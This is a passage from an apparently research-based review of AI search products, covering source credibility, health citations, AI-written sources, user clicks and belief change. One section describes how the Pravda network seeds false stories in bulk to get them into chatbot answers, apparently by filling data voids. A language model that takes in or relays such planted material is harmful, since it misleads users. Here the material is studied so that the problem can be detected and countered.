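Grossman and colleagues added political queries to their comparison of three Google products. They asked what each current member of the US Congress and each runner-up in the last election was known for. AI Overviews appeared for 93.8% of these queries. The researchers looked up the sources' credibility in Media Bias/Fact Check.

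| Credibility rating | Organic results | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or low | 10.6% | 11.4% | 15.0% |
| Low only | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The researchers call sources with medium or low ratings "questionable", and nearly all of these had medium ratings. Only about half of the sources had any rating. The gap between organic results and AI Overviews is so small that an opposite difference of one or two percentage points among the unrated sources would cancel it. Gemini's gap is harder to explain this way. It reflects Gemini's greater use of Fandom, which hosts wikis written by fans, and Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. AI Overviews cited *The New York Times*, Politico and AP News more often than organic search did. Both AI products cited government sites such as congress.gov less often, although these sites are responsible for publishing politicians' voting records.

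The researchers also examined the answers to 1,000 debate questions, such as "Should LGBT rights be protected by law?" Of the AI Overviews, 33.4% opened with a yes or no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. AI Overviews took sides on whether armies should use robots and whether governments should restrict meat to slow global warming.

An opening "yes" is sometimes appropriate. Experts largely agree on the facts behind some debate questions, and a neutral answer to those would create false balance. On immigration reform, the answer depends on people's values as well as the facts. An answer can also open by taking one side and treat the other fairly later, though many readers will have stopped by then. It would help to know how many openings said yes and how many said no. Chen and Choi found that one-sided retrieval results usually supported "yes", so a large excess of yeses could mean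 that the retriever had influenced the answers.

On breaking news, Google mostly avoids the problem by not showing an AI Overview. One appeared for only 4.8% of queries that had started trending within the past five days, and for 12.7% of those that had been trending longer. In one exception, an AI Overview named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua hours before it took place. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account supported the claim. No reliable page could have reported the result yet, so the satirical post was the closest match to the question.

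### Health questions

In *Information diversity and authority shifts in Google's AI overviews*, Sünkler, Lewandowski and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to record Google's US results for 900 health queries. AI Overviews appeared for 87.7% of them. The organic results favoured clinical authorities, while the AI Overviews gave more prominence to videos and other user-generated content. YouTube was the second most-cited source.

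For health queries, the overlap between the sources in AI Overviews and the organic results was 46.2%, close to what Kirsten and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found for general queries. If the measures are comparable, AI Overviews follow Google's ordinary ranking no more closely for health queries than for general ones, even though Google says it takes particular care over reliability on health topics.

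SE Ranking, which sells search-optimisation software, found a similar shift in a much larger study of more than 50,000 health queries in Germany. According to its *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites*, YouTube was the most-cited site in AI Overviews but only 11th in organic results. More than 65% of the cited sources came from sites without formal medical review. Digital Watch's *AI Overviews leans heavily on YouTube for health information* reports that government health bodies received less than 0.5% of the citations.

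Google replied, according to eWEEK's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries*, that health authorities and licensed doctors also publish on YouTube. This is a fair objection to both studies, because a count of YouTube citations doesn't distinguish a hospital's lecture on heart disease from a supplement seller's sales pitch. Someone would have to look up who made each video to learn how many of the speakers were qualified. Still, a site that publishes only reviewed material gives readers some assurance before they open a page, and YouTube doesn't.

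The effect on source diversity is just as hard to judge. BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025) argues that the old results page, with its mixture of health agencies, hospitals, patient forums and wellness blogs, let patients check one source against another. As an example of what replaced that page, it cites an AI Overview that gave confident, detailed instructions for cleaning one's teeth with coconut oil. Adding YouTube videos may make the sources more diverse, but people who read only the summary still miss the chance to compare them.

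Google sometimes shows an AI Overview on the same results page as a featured snippet, which is a prominently displayed extract from a single web page. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues examined 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care and found that the two were often inconsistent when they appeared together. A parent who saw both would learn that the question was less settled than either answer suggested, but would get little help deciding which to trust.

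Google's treatment of Covid has changed much more than its treatment of other health subjects. Aral and colleagues ran the same queries in 2024 and 2025, including 168 about Covid. AI Overviews answered 1% of the Covid queries in the first year and 66% in the second. They already answered about half of other health queries in 2024, so Google was probably holding them back on Covid specifically. The researchers link the change to President Trump's January 2025 executive order ending federal efforts against Covid misinformation on online platforms. Two snapshots a year apart can't establish that link, and Google may have had other reasons, such as greater confidence in its model.

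Only half of the AI answers about Covid showed sources, compared with 92% of answers on other subjects. When a Covid answer showed no sources, readers could not tell whether the advice came from a health agency or a blog.

### Pages that AI wrote

An audit published in May 2026, *Synthetic Sources?*, measured how often AI search cites AI-generated text. The researchers typed 712 questions about politics, health and the environment into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected 26,266 different cited pages and could extract the text of 19,154. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, classified about 16% of those as machine-written.

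| | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited pages judged AI-generated | 27.8% | 14.7% | 9.4% | 7.3% |

Based on the page counts, these rates appear to include pages whose text the researchers could not extract. If so, the true rates are somewhat higher.

These results depend on the detector's accuracy. The researchers first tested it on 200 texts by people and 200 by recent language models, and it classified all of them correctly. They then tested it on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishers of AI-generated material. Assuming AI wrote all of these articles, the detector missed 31.4% of them. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written pages among those cited, and never misclassified human writing, about 23% of the cited pages would be AI-written.

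False positives could make the figure too high, but probably not by much. A detector that makes no mistakes on 200 human texts could still wrongly flag up to about 1.5% of human texts in general, which would account for little more than one of the 16 percentage points. However, the human texts in the test all dated from before 2022, so it doesn't show how the detector classifies writing by people who use AI to correct their grammar, as many now do.

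The 25 most-cited sites supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. The rest were scattered over more than 1,700 sites, and two-thirds of the sites with any such page had just one. Mass-produced content on a few large sites therefore doesn't explain the result. The drawback of the wide spread of citations described earlier is that nobody is likely to have checked most of these sites.

Machine-written pages can be accurate, and the researchers did not check whether these were. They also had no ordinary search results for comparison, so the 16% may just reflect how much of the web is now written by AI. The study by Kakimov and colleagues, described earlier, provides part of that comparison for AI Overviews.

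### Russian propaganda in chatbot answers

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It has produced millions of articles, but few people seem to read them. The Decoder reports that one site in the network had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested in February 2025 that the network's real audience was chatbots.

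A month later, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers, and seven cited Pravda articles. NewsGuard concluded that the network was "grooming" language models, meaning that it published falsehoods in bulk to get them into the models' training data or the search results that chatbots read.

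Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They thought the cause might instead be data voids, the shortage of reliable pages described earlier. On 22 April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

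| Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Three well-known claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Five of NewsGuard's questions | 160 | 14 |
| Five about obscure details found in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

The obscure details included claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations for all kinds of questions, whereas a data void would produce them only where reliable pages were missing. The table fits the data void explanation.

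The difference between 33% and 5% has several possible causes. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, chose obscure ones, and counted some answers that had identified a claim as disinformation. The chatbots may also have improved in the weeks between the tests. In a later, informal check described by the University of Technology Sydney (2025), ChatGPT and Copilot called two of NewsGuard's stories false and linked to fact-checkers. But in an undated press release, *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection*, NewsGuard says that leading chatbots still repeated false stories 20% of the time. Several repeated the false claim that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had staged drone incidents at airports, citing Pravda articles as evidence.

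The two explanations are less opposed than the dispute suggests. A newly invented story always starts in a data void, because no reliable outlet has had a reason to write about something that never happened. A propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to publish many versions of such stories. Deliberate manipulation of search results would therefore also produce the pattern in the table. Lawfare takes a middle position, arguing that some false stories spread into AI answers as a side effect of wide repetition and that others result from direct attempts to corrupt the systems.

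The evidence counts against the idea that the Pravda network has changed the models themselves. Nearly all the Pravda citations in the experiment came from Copilot. If the models had absorbed Pravda's articles from training data, there would be no obvious reason for one product to cite them so much more than the others. Copilot also cited by far the most AI-generated pages in the audit described above, so weak filtering of its search results may explain both findings. Asking the chatbots the same questions with web search switched off would test more directly whether the models have changed.

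The remedy depends on the cause. Developers would have to remove groomed material from training data, but a fact-checker can fill a data void by publishing one good page that answers the question in the words people use.

Even when a chatbot rejects a false claim, the way it cites the source can mislead. Of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda, 30 did not use the links to support the claim. But about a third of those 30 presented Pravda as one side of conflicting reports, which treats a propaganda site as an ordinary news outlet.

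### Whose comments represent Reddit

Fringe sites can gain from AI search when no other sites cover a subject. On a busy forum, however, people with unusual views or experiences are at a disadvantage because their comments compete with thousands of others. *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, published in September 2026, audits Reddit Answers, a tool that searches Reddit's discussions and combines comments into one answer. The researchers took 10,000 questions from 20 advice and support communities, ten large and ten small, and submitted each one three times.

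| | Comments in the answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Median position by votes within the discussion (1 is highest) | 0.91 | 0.45 for comments left out |
| Median time after the original post | 1.2 hours | 5.9 hours for comments left out |
| Direct replies to the original post | 92% | 53% of all comments |
| Score of zero or below | 0.5% | 5.1% of all comments |

The tool strongly favoured comments that were already popular. Comments with a score of zero or below were about a tenth as common in its answers as on Reddit. Favouring popular comments isn't a bad rule in itself, because popularity partly reflects quality. But early comments also collect more votes because more people see them, and the tool then gives them a second advantage. An unpopular comment may be abusive or wrong, or it may express a minority view that most of the community dislikes, and readers can't tell which from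 its score.

The tool was more likely to select formal comments and less likely to select comments written from personal experience. Popularity and position accounted for only 37% of the disadvantage for personal experience. The tool also rewrote the comments it selected in less personal language. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the words in the comments it quoted, but only 0.06% of the words in its answers. "This drug gave me nightmares for a month" might become "some users report vivid dreams", and the reader then can't tell whether the claim rests on one person's account or hundreds.

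When a question came from a small community, about two-thirds of the posts used to answer it came from larger ones. This could matter a great deal for r/auslegal, a forum on Australian law and one of the ten communities, because advice from a bigger legal forum may apply to another country. But the tool found the post that had originally asked the question more often for small communities (42.6%) than for large ones (35.7%), probably because a large community has more posts that ask nearly the same thing.

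The researchers also argue that better matches don't explain why the tool drew on other communities. For 79.3% of the questions they checked, the original post was closer in meaning to the question than anything the tool retrieved. But this comparison is biased toward the original post, because the researchers wrote each question by condensing that post.

General chatbots may cite these communities rarely or not at all. For 1,000 of the questions, the researchers made two OpenAI models search the web before answering. GPT-4o-mini never cited Reddit in 2,105 citations, and GPT-5 cited it seven times in 2,065. Both mostly cited institutions such as the Mayo Clinic and Britain's National Health Service. Institutional pages are the right choice for someone deciding whether a symptom is dangerous, but they may not explain what living with the condition is like.

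### What credibility ratings assume

Most of the audits in this section depend on someone's list of credible sites. These lists are useful, and their makers usually consider factors such as a site's record of corrections and false stories. But the makers also decide who counts as authoritative, and those decisions can change an audit's result.

Auditors often have to leave out unrated sites, and they then measure credibility only among sites prominent enough to have been rated. Yang's quality ratings covered 71.5% of the news outlets but 80.8% of the citations, so the outlets without ratings were cited less than average. Many unrated sites are likely to be local, foreign or specialised. For example, a list made to assess news will rarely include a water board's website.

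The results also depend on the cut-off for low quality. Yang counted scores below 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, as low quality. This category included indiatimes.com, the site of a major Indian media group and the news site that Google's models cited most. By this measure, the share of low-quality citations was nearly ten percentage points higher for people in India than for Americans, after adjusting for other differences. Some of that gap may reflect real problems with the sources, and some may come from how the cut-off classified this one very large site.

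Combining several lists reduces the influence of any single rater. The scores Yang used merge five sets of ratings, including those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, by extracting what they have in common. But Goldman's point about copied testimony also applies to raters. If they use similar criteria or consult one another's verdicts, their agreement adds less evidence than five separate investigations would.

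Ratings also apply to whole sites, so they can be wrong for individual pages. *Synthetic Sources?* found that government sites among the 25 most-cited sites received about 8% of all citations. That figure overstates reliance on official sources, because more than two-fifths of those citations went to PubMed Central, a US government archive of journal articles by researchers around the world. The government hosts those papers but doesn't vouch for their conclusions. In the earlier aspirin example, the health agency's 2014 guideline would also get full marks for credibility, even though the agency had replaced it.

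These problems matter less when auditors use one list to compare two products, because many of the errors affect both. The comparison fails if the errors affect one product more than the other. An engine that cited more Indian newspapers or unrated specialist sources could seem less credible than its rival without being less accurate.

Source ratings matter more when they decide what people see instead of only describing it. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, reports a proposal that AI Overviews should rank their cited sources by authority. NewsGuard offers its ratings as a filter for chatbots, and says that a model with the filter repeated none of the false stories in its test. Because NewsGuard rates the sites, audits the chatbots and sells the filter, its results need confirmation from someone with less to gain. Any such filter also needs a rule for unrated sites. Blocking them all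 would remove legitimate pages, such as a water board's notice, along with propaganda, but allowing them would let a propaganda network evade the filter by registering a new address.

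## What people read when given links or answers

The audits in earlier sections counted the sources that search products show and cite, but people may not open those sources or believe what they read. If an AI Overview cites a cardiologist's dissenting essay as its fifth source, an audit counts the citation even if no one opens the essay. To learn what people open and believe, researchers have to observe them directly.

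### Choosing from a list of links

Robertson and colleagues (2023) compared the news that Google showed people with the news they visited during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. Participants stated their party allegiance in a survey and installed a browser extension that recorded their search results and browsing. According to Northeastern University, the researchers analysed 102,114 search results for 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 for 418 people in 2020.

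People's politics were only weakly and inconsistently related to how partisan or unreliable their search results were, but more consistently related to the results they chose. Citing an early version of the paper, Hendrix (2022) reports in *'Strong' Republicans Asymmetrically Select Into Echo Chambers When Searching Google, Researchers Conclude* that unreliable news made up 2.1% of what people saw in 2018 and 3.6% of what they visited. In 2020 the shares were 0.77% and 2.1%. The gap was widest among strongly right-wing users, according to a summary by Nature Asia.

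The results suggest that readers' own choices contributed more to partisan reading than Google's ranking did. Some visits didn't start from a search, because people also went straight to their favourite sites. The participants were a few hundred volunteers, and the researchers warned that the findings don't show that Google's algorithms are free of problems.

When an AI system answers a question, it makes much of the final selection of sources that readers would make themselves from a list of links. This could steer people away from unreliable sites they would have picked, if the system chooses better than they do.

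### Clicks when an AI summary appears

The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 68,879 different Google searches. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) report that about 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked a source cited in the overview on only 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked ordinary results about half as often as on pages without an overview.

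This comparison can't show that the overviews caused the difference. Google shows them more often for questions, and many questions need only a short answer. After the researchers adjusted for query form and differences between people, an overview was still associated with roughly half the odds of a click for short queries, and with a smaller difference for longer ones. Pew also collected the results pages in April, weeks after the searches, and some pages had probably changed. A click on a link that had since disappeared would not have counted as a click on a result.

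Agarwal and Sen avoided these problems with a randomised experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). In January and February 2026, their browser extension hid AI Overviews from 374 people for two weeks, while 396 others used Google as usual. More than 95% of participants noticed no change or weren't sure. The experiment's figures cover only searches for which Google produced an overview, whether or not the person saw it.

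| Measure | Overview shown | No overview shown |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a click on a result (Chapekis and colleagues) | 8% | 15% |
| Visits that ended the browsing session (Chapekis and colleagues) | 26% | 16% |
| Clicks to outside sites per search (Agarwal and Sen) | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click (Agarwal and Sen) | 72% | 54% |

The overviews therefore reduced clicks by 38%. Agarwal (2026), in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, later revised this to 39.8%. People didn't search more often to make up for it. Google produced overviews for 42% of searches, so clicks across all searches fell by about 16%.

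The experiment also suggests that Pew's comparison was less misleading than it might have been, because the two kinds of search led to similar numbers of clicks when no overview was shown. Searches whose overviews were hidden by the extension averaged 0.61 clicks, compared with 0.66 for searches that never had one. The participants all used Chrome on a desktop computer and took paid surveys, so this similarity may not hold for other people.

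The first organic result lost the most clicks. It received 0.12 clicks per search when an overview appeared at the top of the page, down from 0.23. Overviews lower on the page had no measurable effect, although Google may use that position for different kinds of queries. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that citations inside overviews supplied only about 8% of all clicks. Visitors also spent no longer on the sites they reached, contrary to Google's claim that overviews send websites better traffic.

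These studies counted clicks without recording which viewpoints the pages expressed. They show that fewer people open sources, but not whether minority viewpoints lose more readers than majority ones.

### One-sided questions

People's search queries often reflect their existing beliefs. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and wrote a search query. The correlation between their beliefs and the direction of the query was 0.34, although only 8% said they had wanted to confirm their beliefs.

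The researchers then randomly assigned people to opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". In one study people searched Google, and in another they read ChatGPT's reply. The table shows how far apart the two query groups' beliefs were afterwards, in standard deviations.

| Topic | Google results | ChatGPT reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |
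| Future gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |

The ChatGPT replies mentioned the opposing view, but readers' beliefs still shifted toward the query's slant. This fits the laboratory finding that retrievers tend to favor documents that share a query's slant. However, ChatGPT wrote these replies without a web search, so a language model can have the same effect without retrieval.

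Broader information changed beliefs more. In another study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. On a scale where higher numbers meant a more positive view of ageing, their average belief was 3.98 when Leung and Urminsky had instructed the chatbot to cover several perspectives, and 3.40 when it gave the most relevant answer. People rated the two versions as equally useful. Leung and Urminsky measured which way beliefs moved, but not whether they became more accurate. On a question with a well-established answer, the same instruction could create false balance.

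In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested whether conversational search makes people's queries more one-sided. They asked 115 people to research a disputed US policy, such as forgiving student debt, and write a short essay. Participants used a conventional search page, a chatbot built on GPT-4, or the same chatbot with links to its sources. For each topic, all three systems drew on the same 47 documents, with roughly equal numbers for and against the policy.

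For each person, the researchers subtracted the percentage of queries that opposed the person's existing view from the percentage that supported it. The average difference was about 1 percentage point for the search page, 15 for the chatbot and 16 for the chatbot with links. People made three or four queries each, so with either chatbot, supporting queries outnumbered opposing ones by about one for every two people.

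The effect on opinions was less clear. People's stated attitudes barely changed in any group, and their essays were equally one-sided across groups. But when the researchers showed everyone two new articles, chatbot users favoured the one on their own side more strongly than users of the search page did. Chatbot users' agreement with the two articles differed by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for search page users.

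The form of the queries may explain some of this. "Student loan forgiveness" is a natural search-box query and takes no side, whereas a full question often does. The search page also used approximate word matching to find documents, while the chatbots used embeddings, so the experiment compares whole products. In a second experiment with 213 people, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion made queries even more one-sided.

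### Persuasion and accuracy

A slanted summary can change opinions even when ordinary links remain below it. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results pages about debated health issues. Summaries that stressed benefits or harms moved attitudes in that direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with pages that had no summary. Summaries at the top of the page had more effect on attitudes than those in the middle. The experiment used only one-sided summaries, so it can't measure how often real ones mislead people.

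People's reactions also vary widely. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of cases and moved away from it in 19.3%. Participants sometimes misread which side the AI was on, which may account for some of these changes.

Few experiments have measured whether people end up with correct beliefs. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) did so with 261 people and three health questions that medical reviews had already answered, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. One group saw ten links. The second saw the links below an AI overview that the researchers had set to give the wrong answer. The third had both, plus a chatbot that coached them in checking sources but didn't answer the question itself.

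| | Links only | Wrong overview | Wrong overview and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |

The wrong overview reduced correct answers by 23 percentage points but barely changed people's confidence. Coaching may have helped a little, but it also took up time that people could have spent reading. Across the experiment, 62% of those who opened a result answered correctly, compared with 40% of those who didn't. However, more people opened results in the group that had no wrong overview to mislead them, so this difference doesn't prove that reading the pages helped.

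Bink and colleagues didn't test a correct overview. Aral and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which AI search halved the time people needed and was about as accurate as conventional search when the model was right. If people are as accurate with a correct answer as with links, and 23 points less accurate with a wrong one, a system that is wrong on one question in ten would lower accuracy by about two points while saving a lot of time. This is a rough estimate that combines results from different experiments. A correct overview might improve accuracy on hard questions, such as the one about traction, which only 32.6% of all participants answered correctly.

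### Positions that readers would not have clicked on

One argument for AI answers is that they show opposing positions to people who would never have opened a page defending them. The study by Robertson and colleagues supports the premise, since people chose more partisan news than Google showed them. But the argument holds only if the system finds the opposing position and describes it fairly, people read that part of the answer, and it adds something to the titles and extracts they already see in a list of links.

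*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant experiment, which ran on *The Washington Post*'s website in October and November 2024. It compared 26,639 readers who saw ordinary semantic search results with 10,922 who saw such results below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. Both groups used the same archive and retrieval system, so the experiment isolates the effect of adding an answer.

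The researchers measured how many topics each person's reading covered, giving less weight to topics that took up little of it. With AI answers, the average rose from 4.58 to 5.55, and the ten most popular topics' share of reading fell from 40.7% to 36.7%. People also had more topics in common with one another.

For these figures, the researchers counted every displayed answer as read and inferred its topics from the articles it cited. When they counted only the articles people opened, the range of topics per person did not differ significantly. Covering more topics also doesn't mean covering more viewpoints. Since every article came from one newspaper, the experiment can't show whether AI answers lead people to a wider range of publishers.

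The argument is therefore plausible for systems that deliberately look for several positions, like the broader chatbot tested by Leung and Urminsky. It is weaker for ordinary AI search because retrievers often miss a position, and people's beliefs still followed the query they had been given even with a brief mention of the other side.

### Cues for judging sources

A list of links shows who published each page before anyone clicks. Critics of AI answers argue that a written summary removes this information, so readers can no longer tell a health agency's claim from a supplement seller's. This would make people's judgements worse only if they used the information well when they had it and don't recover it by checking the sources.

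In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people identical information labelled as either AI-generated or ordinary search results, and people trusted it less with the AI label. Adding references raised their trust in AI answers, but invalid references raised it as much as valid ones. Some chatbots cite broken or invented links, so a citation is a poor sign that an answer is reliable unless someone opens it.

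Making sources more visible doesn't ensure that people open them. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) compared four ways of displaying sources in a study of 394 people. The more visible designs led people to hover over sources more often, but people rarely clicked on them in any of the four.

Many chatbot answers contain no links. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a chatbot made a claim or recommendation that a user could check. The chatbots referred to research, experts or other outside authorities in 31.9% of their answers but gave a web address in only 1.33%. Users went back to the same chatbot to ask for support or dispute the answer 28.7% of the time. That figure includes arguments about faulty code as well as doubts about sources, and the records don't show whether users checked anything outside the chat.

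People don't always judge lists of links well either. In the experiment by Bink and colleagues, about twice as many extracts answered only "yes" as answered only "no", but the "yes" extracts received 96.9% of the first clicks on either kind. The correct answer to two of the three questions was "no". One participant took a secure web connection as a sign that a site was trustworthy.

People who saw the incorrect AI overview gave less accurate answers, even though the same page had ten links with details about each site available. An AI summary can therefore weaken people's judgement without removing those details, if it leads them to stop looking. A chatbot that shows only its answer also makes the details harder to find.
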